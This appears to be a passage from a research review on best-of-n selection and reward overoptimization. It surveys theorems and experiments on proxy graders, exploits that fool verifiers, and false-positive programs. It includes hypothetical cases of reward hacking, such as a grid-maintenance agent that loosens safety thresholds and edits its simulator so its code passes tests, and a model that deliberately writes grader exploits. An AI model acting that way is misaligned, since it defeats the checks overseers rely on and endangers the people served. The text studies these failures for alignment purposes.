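These results are reassuring about independent errors in those models. They are less informative about exploits, since a sample of 16,000 answers would probably not include an exploit that occurs once in a million answers. Light tails also cannot fully explain the effects of selection, because Gao and colleagues measured a fall in true reward under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the quality of the answers.

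### Finding the best n

Khalaf and colleagues drop the assumption that error is independent and look only at how true reward varies with proxy rank. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers with rank u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of r(u) under the density n·u^(n−1), so raising n moves weight toward the high ranks. They prove that, as n grows, this expected reward either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once.

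The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If r(u) = 0.474u − 0.718u² + 0.333u³, the expected true reward of best-of-n rises until about n = 3, falls until about n = 21 and then rises again. The theorem holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once, because averaging over ranks can remove changes of direction but can't create new ones.

With that restriction, true reward may follow four patterns. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking). Reward hacking is inevitable only under certain conditions, although the title of their theorem refers to its "inevitability". Best-of-n must eventually get worse if true reward declines toward the very top of the proxy ranking, but it need not if the highest-scoring answers are also the best ones.

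Their procedure for choosing n, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers for which the developers have both a proxy score and a true reward, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use on every answer. It turns the proxy scores into ranks, estimates how expected true reward changes with n, and finds the n at which the change is zero. It can also tune two gentler methods. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the top scorer. In a simulation with 60,000 answers to one prompt, where the proxy scores were wrong only for the top 5% of answers, a tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

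HedgeTune depends on having examples of the failures beforehand. In the worked example, a set of 1,000 scored answers has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. True reward would then appear to rise all the way up the ranking, and the procedure would not stop at n = 26 or at any other n.

### Average reward and win rate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-n can get to a better model that the developers would like to imitate. They assume that the grader's squared error, averaged over the base model's answers, is δ², so the grader is accurate on typical answers but may be far off on rare ones. They also assume that the better model doesn't depend too heavily on answers the base model seldom writes. They measure this with a number C, which is how many times more likely the better model is than the base model to write a given answer,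 averaged over the better model's answers. If the better model writes only the best 1% of what the base model writes, C is 100.

With R as the largest possible reward, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the better model's expected true reward by at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/δ)/n + δ·√n

provided that n is large enough compared with C. The first term is the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the better model's answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the cost of trusting the grader. It follows from the n-times limit: if no answer has become more than n times as likely, the average squared error on the selected answers is at most n·δ², and the square root of that is δ·√n.

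The best choice of n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall that shrinks like δ^(2/3) as the grader improves. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, and that for some graders the harm grows like √n. They also prove that every method, however much computation it uses, has a worst-case shortfall of at least a quarter of √C·δ. If δ is 0.001, then ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n, while the lower bound for any method is 0.001. Best-of-n does worse than that bound because it needs a large n to find good answers, but its only protection against the grader's mistakes is a small n. Huang and colleagues add that developers may have no way of knowing at what n the harm begins, especially for an individual prompt.

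The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, draws n answers and uses their scores to compute a cutoff. It then goes through a second batch in order, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one accepted. A setting called β limits how much likelier any answer can become, so increasing n does not weaken the guarantee. The rule comes from a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the increase in an answer's probability. Increasing the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but raises C to about 101. With the right β, the method's guarantee matches the limit for all methods up to a constant.

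The right β depends on C and δ, which developers seldom know. In tests on grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's held steady. But Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that in most of those experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n did better than the new method or needed fewer samples. Adam Block co-wrote both papers.

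Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion by measuring success as the win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. They also measure the grader's error through comparisons, as the share m of pairs of base-model answers that it puts in the wrong order. They argue that this suits reward models, which learn from comparisons. Squared error, by contrast, changes if every score is doubled, even though best-of-n still picks the same answer.

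On this measure, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most about n·m·log(1/m), plus a term for how much the better model relies on answers too rare to appear in n draws. Sriraman and Block then show that every method has almost as large a shortfall for some grader and some better model. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But the guarantee is weak for a noisy grader. The noise in the worked example puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, and the bound already exceeds 1, the highest possible win rate, at n = 3, even with the constant left out. But best-of-100 wins about 92% of comparisons in that example before the exploits are added.

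The example with the exploits added also shows why the two verdicts differ. From n = 30 to n = 100, expected true reward falls from 1.11 to 0.65. The win rate peaks at about 85% near n = 50 and is still about 83% at n = 100. In the win rate, an exploit counts as at most one loss per comparison, whether its true reward is −10 or −1,000. At −1,000, expected true reward at n = 30 would be about −28, but the win rate would be the same. Huang and colleagues prove their lower bound with rare answers whose rewards the grader gets badly wrong, and such answers hardly affect a win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and a well-chosen n is near-optimal on both.

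For a chatbot that competes with other chatbots, win rate may be the natural measure. Turner's warning is about plans that could be far worse than the alternative they beat, and for those the average reward matters more. A guarantee on win rate does not limit how bad the occasional bad answer is, and Sriraman and Block prove that a small share of misordered pairs does not guarantee a good average reward. They also prove that Huang and colleagues' method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate, so neither method is best for both purposes.

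Even on win rate, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw n answers and return one at random from the best n/M, where M is a fixed number. As n grows, this becomes Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they derive it differently. The bound on its shortfall has a term that grows with M but none that grows with n. In the worked example with M = 30, the method matches best-of-30 at n = 30, with an expected true reward of 1.11. As n increases, its expected true reward approaches 1.24, while that of ordinary best-of-n falls toward −10. Developers still have to choose M, and with M = 1,000 and a very large n, the method would be choosing almost entirely from exploits.

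### What the proofs assume

All these results assume that the system draws its n answers independently from a base model that the grader's scores do not change. Search that scores partial answers breaks this assumption, and the limit on how much likelier an answer can become then multiplies with each selection step.

The guarantee covers one choice at a time, so a related difficulty arises when an agent makes many decisions. MIRI lists poor behavior under repeated use among the limits of quantilizers, along with their dependence on the base distribution. If a base model writes an exploit once in a million answers, best-of-100 may return about 100 exploits over a million prompts, compared with about one from the base model alone.

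The proofs also take the base model's exploit rate as given, but a model that aims at the grade would change that rate. Suppose a model knows the flaw in the grader and writes the exploit in half its samples. Best-of-2 then returns the exploit on 75% of prompts. The n-times limit still holds, but here the limit is 1, which is true of any probability.

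## What can be proved about searching every possible plan

An agent that searches every possible plan has no base model to limit the damage a bad grader can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information a grader would have to contain for such an agent to be safe. Under their assumptions, this can easily be more than any developer could supply.

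### The setting

Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts, and an outcome is everything that follows. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. In one of their examples, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid. The policy covers how the agent edits, tests and runs the code, and the outcome is the full record of requests, data and logs that follows.

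The true reward function gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Nobody can write this function down, so the designer supplies a proxy, which might be a formula or a reward model trained on comparisons. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

In the grid example, the proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could patch either loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

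### What counts as a catastrophe

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected true reward from such a policy is called the contemporary value, since the world stays roughly as people left it.

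The other case is a highly capable agent with an uninformed proxy, such as a superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network. The robot would rearrange the world into something arbitrary, and people would lose most of what they value. The best expected true reward in this case is the primordial value.

Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two values. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value and must be at least the primordial value plus half the associated standard deviation of the true reward. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than deploying a useless agent, but it can be much better than what a malicious agent would do.

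In November 2026, the same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, criticized the lower of these reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They called it "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would bring about. They replaced it with the value of a very simple random course of events that has no connection to what people want. In the game Minecraft, this might be a world of random blocks, which would contain no city but also none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that a designer afraid of spiders would hate most. Under the assumptions of the theorem below, the change makes no difference to the lower reference point, because every outcome chosen without information about the true reward has the same expected value.

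### How many bits the proxy needs

The attainability of an outcome is the chance, judged before anyone knows the environment, that a capable agent could bring it about by trying. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, V† the threshold, V̄ the primordial value and σ̄ its standard deviation. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

bits of information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

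Here D(a, b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the set of results an agent could achieve gives no information about which outcomes are good.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable. Suppose also that the threshold is 90% and that 95% of uninformed policies lead to safe outcomes, because an agent that acts aimlessly changes little.

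The derivation assigns every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draws one label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. A label is much like a user's question, and the outcomes that share it are like the possible answers. The designer doesn't know which question will come up, so the proxy has to rank a safe answer first for about 90% of the million questions.

Identifying a safe answer to one question takes about 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000. Doing so for 90% of the questions takes about 9 bits per question, averaged over all the questions. The designer saves about half a bit per question because it doesn't matter which ones the proxy gets wrong. That leaves about 8.5 bits per question, or 8.5 million bits in all. The designer can't reduce this total further, because information about one question doesn't help with another.

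Suppose a proxy with much less information puts 1,000 known safe outcomes at the top of its ranking. There is about a 0.1% chance that the agent can attain any of them. Otherwise the agent takes the attainable outcome that happens to score highest, which is safe one time in 1,000. The agent therefore reaches a safe outcome about 0.2% of the time, compared with 95% for an untrained agent.

Attainability matters much more than the rarity of safe outcomes. If safe outcomes were a thousand times rarer, the requirement would only double, to about 17.5 million bits, because the number of bits needed to single one out grows with the logarithm of its rarity. If each outcome were a thousand times less likely to be attainable, the requirement would rise a thousandfold, because the designer would need a contingency plan for a thousand times as many situations.

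For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate depends on safe outcomes being so rare that singling one out takes about as much information as describing it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 were safe, ten bits would be enough to single one out, however long its full description was.

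Whether the requirement is feasible depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The worked case requires 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte. A human comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so supplying them through comparisons alone would take at least 8.5 million comparisons. But developers usually build a reward model from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which also carries information about what people want. A network with 8 billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 128 billion bits, which is more than enough if one outcome in a million is attainable but far too little if one in a trillion is.

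### A small search with the same proxy

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL divergence penalty for moving away from them. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer may supply, there is a proxy within that limit and a strength of optimization at which the agent does better than the contemporary value.

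Mild optimization helps in the proof because the proxy is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. When optimization begins, expected true reward rises at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the starting policies. But this proxy was chosen to make the proof work, so the theorem does not show that optimizing against any particular trained reward model would help. The gain it guarantees may also be tiny.

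Best-of-n applies a different constraint, but a numerical example shows the same pattern. Suppose that of a million attainable outcomes, 1,000 are safe and 999,000 are unsafe. An ordinary policy leads to a safe outcome 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time, and outcomes within each group are equally likely. Each outcome has a fixed proxy score drawn from a standard normal distribution, with 0.36 added if the outcome is safe. This weak proxy ranks a safe outcome above an unsafe one 60% of the time.

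| Search | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| One ordinary policy | 95% |
| Best of 2 | 96% |
| Best of 100 | 98% |
| Best of 10,000 | 87% |
| Best of 100,000 | 43% |
| Every attainable outcome | 0.5% |

Ordinary policies reach each safe outcome about 19,000 times as often as each unsafe one. A small sample preserves that difference, but a search of every outcome discards it and selects by the proxy alone. Best-of-n can therefore work with a reward model that contains far fewer bits than Theorem 1 requires.

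Normally distributed errors were harmless in the earlier example without exploits, where each draw had a fresh error. Here an outcome gets the same score every time the system draws it. Since 1,000 outcomes are safe and 999,000 are unsafe, the largest error almost certainly belongs to an unsafe outcome.

### Graders that generalize

The weakest assumption in Theorem 1 is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Trained networks are useful because what they learn from some answers applies to others, so the rewards they assign are not independent. A proof checker is an even clearer exception, since a fairly short program can judge an unlimited number of proofs.

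Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer Theorem 2 as a first step. It divides the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest chance that an agent can reach some outcome in a given group. A group is at least as easy to reach as any single outcome in it, so the requirement may fall.

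They argue that it would not fall much. If similar outcomes are equally attainable, and each policy leads to one definite outcome, an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group of similar ones can't reach any of them. The group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and millions or billions of contingencies remain.

The result is very sensitive to this step. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement in the worked case falls from 8.5 million bits to about 13. The assumption of equal attainability seems reasonable for records that differ in a few log entries, but wrong for a broad group such as all the records in which the grid runs normally and nobody is hurt, because a capable agent could nearly always reach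 one of those.

Using broad groups does not remove the difficulty, because Theorem 2 takes the groups as known, while a real grader has to recognize which group an outcome belongs to. In the grid example, the record left by an agent that edited the simulator may look much like a record of normal operation. Neither theorem establishes how much information a network needs to tell such cases apart, which is an empirical question. The paper's abstract extends the results to every objective that current AI development produces, which is more than the theorems prove.

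The other restrictive assumption is that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues say a fixed proxy is clearly not the best approach. A designer could correct the agent while watching it act, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. In the worked case, a designer who learned which question had come up before scoring the answers would need to supply about 10 bits instead of 8.5 million. That saving depends on the designer judging the outcome correctly and before the harm is done. Marklund and colleagues prove nothing about proxies that change and leave them to future work.

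### What the theorems imply for Turner's warning

Theorem 1 rules out only proxies that contain too few bits, and a proxy identical to the true reward would be safe. If values are nearly independent across a vast number of situations and the designer must fix the proxy in advance, the theorem supports the claim that no grader of feasible size is safe. A proxy with enough bits could still be unsafe, because the bound is only a necessary condition.

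High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a proxy that must agree closely with human values on nearly all states of the world. They prove that when those states form a continuous range, any such standard short of perfection can be met by a proxy that still leads to the worst state under unlimited optimization. This proxy is the true value function with a thin spike added at its lowest point.

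Cross and colleagues illustrate a simpler version with a railway junction, where a proxy agrees with people about every setting of the switches except the one that makes two trains collide, which it ranks highest. If a larger junction had 20 switches and one such setting, the proxy would be right about all but one of 1,048,576 settings. A full search would still choose the collision, though a small random sample would rarely include it. They stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, and they expect the most natural accurate proxies to be well aligned. They recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

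Unlimited optimization of a wrong proxy can be harmless. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, examines an earlier theorem about proxies that omit some of the things people care about. In one example, value is happiness plus beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to zero and leaves a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if people start with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if they start with 2 units of each, for a total of 4. The harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall.

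*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes another favorable case, in which optimization stays useful because extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. Marklund and colleagues exclude that case by limiting true reward to between −1 and 1.

These theorems have little bearing on Turner's claim about motivation. In Theorem 1, an agent that wants high scores and an agent that values exactly what the proxy ranks highly would choose the same policy. If value-child maximized his values over every possible plan, they would therefore need to be as detailed as evaluation-child's grader. This supports Shah's point that slightly wrong values are dangerous under strong selection. Turner denies that value-child would maximize like this, and because the theorem assumes maximization, it can't settle that dispute. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether a system is safe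 once its developers have stopped training it, since it is then no longer explicitly optimizing an outcome-based objective.

The agent in the theorem also knows what each policy will lead to, so the only errors are in how the proxy values the results. Turner and Baker's diamond grader must also predict what a plan will yield, which gives an unlimited search more to exploit.

The two accounts also disagree about simple goals. In Theorem 1, the difficulty comes from the amount of information in the designer's preferences, so a goal the designer can fully state in a few lines should need only a small grader. Turner and Baker expect a superintelligent actor to get around the grader even when the goal is to move a single strawberry.

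## Experiments that measure best-of-n against a known truth

To test whether best-of-n helps, researchers need to know how good the selected answers really are. Some use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the people whose preferences the proxy is meant to predict. Others use problems whose answers can be checked, such as school mathematics or programming tasks with thorough tests.

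The winner's average proxy score can't fall as n grows, because extra draws only add candidates. True reward can behave in three different ways, which people often confuse.

As n grows, true reward may rise by less than the proxy score, which is the optimizer's curse, but selection still helps. True reward may instead level off, because the grader's scores don't separate good answers from bad ones among those it scores highest. Extra draws then waste computation but don't make the answers worse. Or true reward may fall, which is overoptimization. Even then, it may stay above the base model's average well past the peak, so drawing too many answers can still be better than drawing one.

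Slow growth in true reward as n rises doesn't by itself show that the grader is bad. If true reward is normally distributed, the answer a perfect grader picks averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean at n = 100, 3.24 at n = 1,000 and 3.85 at n = 10,000, so each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before.

### A reward model in the place of people

The effects of selection are small, so measuring them takes many human comparisons, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. A base model generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy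 and scored the winners with the gold model.

Gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Measured from the base model's average, it followed the curve

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

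The formula multiplies out to α√KL − β × KL. The first term grows much as the best of n normal draws does, while the second is a penalty that grows faster. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to the base model's average at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence is roughly log n − 1, gold reward that peaks at n = 100 doesn't fall back to that average until about n = 5 million.

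True reward fell much more steeply in the earlier example with one disastrous answer in 1,000, and was below the base model's average once n reached about 180. The gentler slope that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that their proxies were somewhat wrong about many ordinary answers rather than wildly wrong about a few.

Larger proxies overoptimized less. The penalty β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in step with the logarithm of its number of parameters. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the error on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

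The size of the base model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared base models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger model wrote better answers to begin with, so it gained less from selection. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. One would expect this from Turner's distinction, because a base model that never sees the score can't use extra ability against the grader. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only two model sizes, both small by present standards.

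There is also some support for Shah's view that it matters little what does the selecting. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward. But when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants in terms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with d, and they use the amount by which its slope exceeds α to measure regressional Goodhart. That effect alone would not make gold reward fall if errors were independent and normally distributed, so they attribute most of the penalty β to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, β shrinks with size because larger proxies score unfamiliar answers more accurately. They warn that the formula may not hold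 for models strong enough to manipulate a proxy, an adversarial effect they do not expect their experiments to capture.

In one example from the experiment, the winners were the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
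| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for a single question are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. Still, the wrong answers that scored highest here are ordinary mistakes, as Turner's argument predicts for an unmotivated base model, and none looks like an attempt to fool anyone.

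The last row also shows a weakness of the design. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's own standard the best result came at n = 30,000, though most people who know the riddle would disagree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want is another source of overoptimization, and that their experiments leave it out. Measured by human judgement, selection could therefore go wrong at a smaller n than their curves suggest.

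### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that training a proxy on more comparisons made it safer to use for selecting answers, but found no clean rule for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and test it on more recent models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each.

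With M as the number of comparisons and K as the KL divergence in nats, they find that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning starts from a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these answers is relevant. Two limits then apply to the expected gain.

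One limit comes from the amount of selection. However good the grader is, moving K nats away from a base model that ignores reward can't raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the remaining answers, so the best guess for each is the average reward. The system can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM answers covered by the data, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

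Once K is larger than about log(pM), further selection can't add much. Since K is roughly log n − 1, the useful number of draws grows with the number of comparisons. The exact rate is uncertain, because the strategy that Aouad and colleagues prove works compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, and so gives information about far fewer than 2M answers. In this model, ten times as much data justifies between three and ten times as many draws.

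This theory predicts that true reward levels off under harder selection, rather than falling, if the proxy scores each answer at its expected reward given the data. Such a proxy gives an average score to an answer unlike anything in the data. The selected answer's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy score, and harder selection can't lower it. This is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction applied to every possible answer. A trained network isn't guaranteed to score answers this way. It may give a high score to an answer unlike any it has seen, so true reward can fall.

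The experiments support the law for the height of the peak. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues took the highest gold reward it reached at any n and measured how that maximum depended on M. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. Because they fitted only the peaks, the law doesn't describe what happens to true reward beyond them. Finding the peaks also required choosing n using the gold scores, which a developer would not have.

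A curve based on log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and very slightly better when the labels are noisy. The tests clearly separate the two curves only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The difference matters when planning data collection. To repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a developer would need 150 million comparisons if log M is right and about 1.2 billion if √log M is right.

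The model also describes a milder case than the closely related one that Marklund and colleagues use. Aouad and colleagues assume a base model that doesn't take reward into account, so when the grader's score carries no information about an answer's quality, that answer is no worse on average than what the base model would have written. For Marklund and colleagues, an arbitrary outcome is far worse than the ordinary one, so uninformative scores at the top of the ranking can be catastrophic. Answers to chat prompts probably resemble the milder case, at least while they all come from the same base model.

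### Selecting against an answer key

When problems have an answer key, best-of-n can be scored without relying on a gold model, whose judgments may be wrong. The earliest clear result comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who used a verifier to choose among solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. With a base model and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then started to decline. They suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search.

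These solutions are "adversarial" only in their effect, since the base model had no access to the verifier's scores. The verifier was trained on only 100 solutions per training problem, so the kinds of mistakes that appear once in several thousand solutions would have been scarce in its training data. This fits the extremal interpretation that Gao and colleagues later gave their own results.

Taking a vote on the final answer among the best-ranked solutions raised accuracy further. The vote worked best with only the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. A likely reason is that highly ranked wrong solutions tend to give different answers, while the right ones give the same answer.

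*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when accuracy starts to fall as n grows. It treats the scores of correct and incorrect solutions to a single problem as two separate distributions. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, only the upper tails matter. If both distributions are normal and the incorrect scores are more spread out, accuracy on that problem goes to zero because the highest score eventually belongs to an incorrect solution, even if correct ones score higher on average. The combinations of behavior at small and large n match the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues described for true reward in general.

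If correct scores have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect ones have μw and σw, Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect solutions catch up at about

n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Suppose two graders both score correct solutions one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct scores. If the standard deviation for incorrect scores is 1.3 with the first grader and 1.2 with the second, the formula gives about 260 draws for the first and about 270,000 for the second. (The approximation is loose, and the exact values are several times higher for both.) Yet the graders are almost equally accurate by the usual measure: the first ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 73% of the time, and the second 74%. A developer would therefore learn very little from an ordinary accuracy test about how large n can safely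 be.

Other experiments found no fall. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics. They compared coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution reached the right answer, with the accuracy of three ways to choose an answer: majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

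Coverage, the share of problems for which the base model produced at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% at 100 solutions to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods failed to select a correct answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting levels off because more draws only make it clearer which answer the base model gives most often, and the vote succeeds only if that answer is right. This leveling off has nothing to do with optimization. Best-of-n with a reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct solution, but the extra coverage at large n comes from problems where perhaps one solution in 100, or fewer, is right, and that solution must outscore all the wrong ones. A flat average may also hide gains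 on some problems and losses on others as n grows.

Coverage is the accuracy that best-of-n would have if the answer key were the grader. By that measure, Brown and colleagues selected from 10,000 candidates without any loss, which suggests that hard selection is harmless when the grader matches the truth. But the answer key was wrong for one of the grade-school problems they also tested. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, never produced the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts. The smaller model did, so its coverage score counted a wrong answer as a solution.

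### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Developers can use tests to grade code even when nobody knows in advance whether it is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, Brown and colleagues raised the share of problems solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The same tests decided which attempts succeeded, so any wrong program that passed counted as a solution. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program, so extra attempts gave faulty programs more chances to pass by luck.

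Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the grader, then checked the programs that passed against a much larger hidden set of tests, which stood for the truth. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with a limited number of tests, they drew at least 200 programs per task from models of varying ability. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, they drew 50 per task. A false positive is a program that passes the ordinary tests and fails the hidden ones.

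When a system samples programs until one passes the tests, false positives limit its accuracy. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct and pass, 5% are wrong and pass, and the rest fail. With enough samples, the system always returns a program, which is correct 80% of the time. More sampling can't raise that figure, because every program that passes has the same 80% chance of being correct.

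The ceiling was lower for weaker models, whose passing programs were more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of these models could never match a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o, however many programs they drew. The false positives the researchers inspected by hand were ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers, and it passed because the limited tests contained only integers.

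The ceiling hardly matters in a small search. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false positives reduce the success rate by at most n times the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, which is another form of the n-times limit. If the verifier accepts one in 1,000 wrong programs, false positives in ten draws lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. It is less of a problem if the verifier sometimes rejects correct programs, because the system can usually draw another.

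So far the curves level off. Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for false positives, since a hidden bug may do more harm than a working program does good, and the curves turned downward. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. With larger penalties it could be zero, meaning the developer should not use the model for the task at all.

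The downturn comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On a single task, every passing program has the same chance of being correct, so trying again is either always worthwhile or never worthwhile. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 80% of programs are correct and 1% are false positives. On hard tasks, 1% are correct and 3% are false positives. The value in the table counts 1 for a correct program and −4 for a false positive.

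| n | Tasks solved | Wrong programs accepted | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.0% | 0.325 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 3.5% | 0.344 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 13.2% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 61.7% | 37.5% | −0.883 |

The system solves most of the easy tasks in one or two attempts. Nearly all later gains come from hard tasks, where three out of four programs that pass are wrong. Accuracy keeps rising as n grows, but the average value peaks at n = 2 and is negative from n = 11 on.

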